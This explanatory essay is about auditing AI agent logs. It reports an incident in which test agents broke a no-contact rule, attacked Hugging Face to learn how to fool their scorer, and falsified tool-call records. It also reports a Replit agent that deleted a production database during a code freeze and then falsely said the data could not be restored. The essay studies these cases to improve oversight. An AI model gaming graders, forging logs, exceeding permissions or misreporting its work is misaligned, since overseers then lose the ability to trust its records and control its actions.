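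The first transcripts METR received were about 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR learned only after receiving a larger set that agents had falsified some of their tool results. An auditor should therefore ask even a cooperative operator how it selected the logs it hands over.

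The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock, and tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also favoured stretches where known times lay close together. Where one agent replied to another's message, the order is clear without a clock because a reply must come after the message it answers.

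### How many attacked, and why

The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, searched the transcripts for agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly tried to help the attack, for example by looking for exposed credentials. A narrower definition would give a lower number. METR also had no human-labelled transcripts, so nobody knows what share of attackers the model caught or what share of harmless agents it wrongly flagged.

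Other evidence strongly supports mass participation. By the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had written an innocent description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analyst didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies by the analyst but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. Reading everything by hand in six days would have been impossible because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

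Motive is harder still to establish. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, a model tagged the reasons it found in their written reasoning:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score them, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
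| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags overlap, but when the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scoring program for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. METR describes the attack as "primarily motivated" by curiosity about the scorer, while OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more.

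The agents' situation supports METR's reading. According to OpenAI, most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, so stealing the answer would have gained them little. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and wanted to find out how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. This explanation is probably right for most of the agents, but written reasoning can be misleading, as it was in the pricing experiments.

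### False entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that agents falsified, so the transcript shows a different command from the one the software ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases that METR knew about from other evidence.

The agents had gained control of part of the software that handled their tool calls, so an auditor could no longer assume the record was independent of them. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, since the results were already false when the software recorded them. To catch a careful forgery, an auditor would need a record from a system the agents couldn't reach.

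OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified tool calls in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log from those transcripts. But METR guessed that a model checking for cheating would have used transcripts like the ones METR received, and neither report resolves the discrepancy.

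### A check for contact

The rule was that these agents should have no contact with one another. A checkable version could be "no agent in an isolated run reads a message that an agent in another run wrote". A checker would need a record of which run made each entry. It would also need a list of isolated runs, because OpenAI allows agents to cooperate in some tests.

The main difficulty would be event typing, which here means separating text that an agent wrote for others from traces of normal use. The board was in a service meant for installing software, so a check limited to the official messaging tool would have found nothing. But agents could also see traces of one another's ordinary downloads there, so flagging every shared entry would produce many false alarms.

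OpenAI's staff had already found contact of this kind. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On June 27, an alert about unusual network activity led responders to an improvised board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. A rebuild of the service on July 6 erased that board. The leaders responsible for the response didn't know that the board had existed or why it mattered, and agents had started a new one by July 8.

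A log check could have helped by identifying the broken rule, which an alert about network activity doesn't do. But it would have helped little unless someone was responsible for acting on the result. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI concluded this in hindsight, and its reports don't include how often these monitors flag benign activity.

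### An agent that confessed

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not allowed to change anything without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live production database, which held real records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

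The public evidence consists mainly of screenshots that Lemkin posted of his conversation with the agent, along with statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. The agent's own account was dramatic and only partly reliable:

| Question | Evidence from people | The agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Was a freeze in force? | Lemkin had ordered one in writing | Yes, and it had ignored the order |
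| Did the agent delete the data? | Masad confirmed that it did | Yes, by running a database command without permission |
| Why? | None | It saw empty query results and "panicked" |
| Could anyone restore the data? | Lemkin did so with Replit's rollback function | No, restoring it was impossible |

The instruction and the deletion establish the breach. The confession adds little, and its explanation deserves scepticism. A language model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation, which may have nothing to do with what caused the action. The agent also said it had destroyed months of work, although Lemkin had been using the tool for little more than a week. Its claim that the data could not be recovered could have done further harm if he had believed it.

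A complete tool log would be better evidence of what the agent did, because it would show the exact command, its target and the result. A checker would still need to know what the command does. The agent named a command ending in "push", which developers use to apply changes to a database's structure, so a search for words like "delete" would have missed it. The freeze makes this easier because any command that changes the production database violates it, even if nothing is deleted.

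Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. That was a better remedy than a stricter audit. Lemkin said the agent violated the freeze again soon afterwards, which suggests that a written instruction alone was a poor safeguard.

### What an airline's chatbot told a customer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the page linked in the reply ruled out bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused.

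In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. In commitment terms, Air Canada was the debtor and Moffatt the creditor, and the chatbot was only the airline's means of communication.

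The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal didn't have to find that the chatbot had made a binding promise. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that he suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. The airline's responsibility for the statement is closer to a dialectical commitment (to the truth of a claim) than to a practical one.

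Moffatt's screenshot showed what the chatbot had written, and the linked page showed that it was wrong, but neither showed that he had relied on the answer. The tribunal accepted his account that he had, which was supported by how promptly he applied. It also found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

This well-known case is limited evidence about language models, because Moffatt used the chatbot a few weeks before ChatGPT's release and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

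### Rulings on other machines' words

A Chinese court later reached the opposite result in a case involving an explicit promise. A user asked a chatbot about a college, and it gave him wrong information and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. He sued, but in a ruling publicised in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court found that the promise didn't bind the company behind the chatbot. The court reasoned that a model can't express a legal intention of its own and that the company hadn't expressed one through it.

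The chatbots' different roles help reconcile the two rulings. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to inform customers about its own services, and the answer concerned a discount that the airline offered. Nobody would expect a general-purpose chatbot to have authority to offer prizes for its errors. An auditor who extracts promises from a log therefore has to ask whether the operator had given the agent authority to make promises of that kind, because the wording of a promise doesn't establish that authority.

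A transcript can also help the defence by showing a damaging statement in context. *Walters v. OpenAI* was a defamation case about ChatGPT falsely telling a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and hadn't believed the claim.

An older case is closer to the purchase log because both sides used software. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's platform, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the trades were binding. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program and up to the time of the trades to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake. The trading records showed the prices but not what the programmer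 knew. This question is harder with a language-model agent because no programmer chose its particular answer.

### Cases that become public

A single case can't show how often log checks work, but it can refute a claim that something is impossible, such as an agent falsifying the record of its own tool calls. It can also reveal which records were missing and prompt better ones, as the flash crash did for US trading.

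All three cases became public because someone noticed the harm and had a reason to report it. Breaches that nobody noticed are missing, as are disputes that two firms settled privately after comparing logs. If checks resolved 990 of 1,000 disputes this way and the other ten reached the press, readers would see only the failures. This selection can also make records look more complete than they usually are. Moffatt had a screenshot, but a customer who closed the chat without saving it might never have brought a claim.

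Investigators' access limits what even a careful report can establish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced its drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called these terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

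The agreed scope also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, which matters most to anyone estimating how often such incidents happen. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months.

Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who knows how an incident unfolded can write a rule that would have caught it. This objection is weaker for the ban on contact than for most rules, because OpenAI had intended the ban beforehand, but it still applies to the decision to treat a software service as a message channel. A fair test would fix the rule and the event types, then apply them to runs that nobody had used to write them. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and only about 1,200 used the main board. Reviewers could take the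 rest, remove any that communicated elsewhere, and measure how often the rule fires on the benign runs that remain. Measuring how often it catches violations would require new incidents or planted ones.
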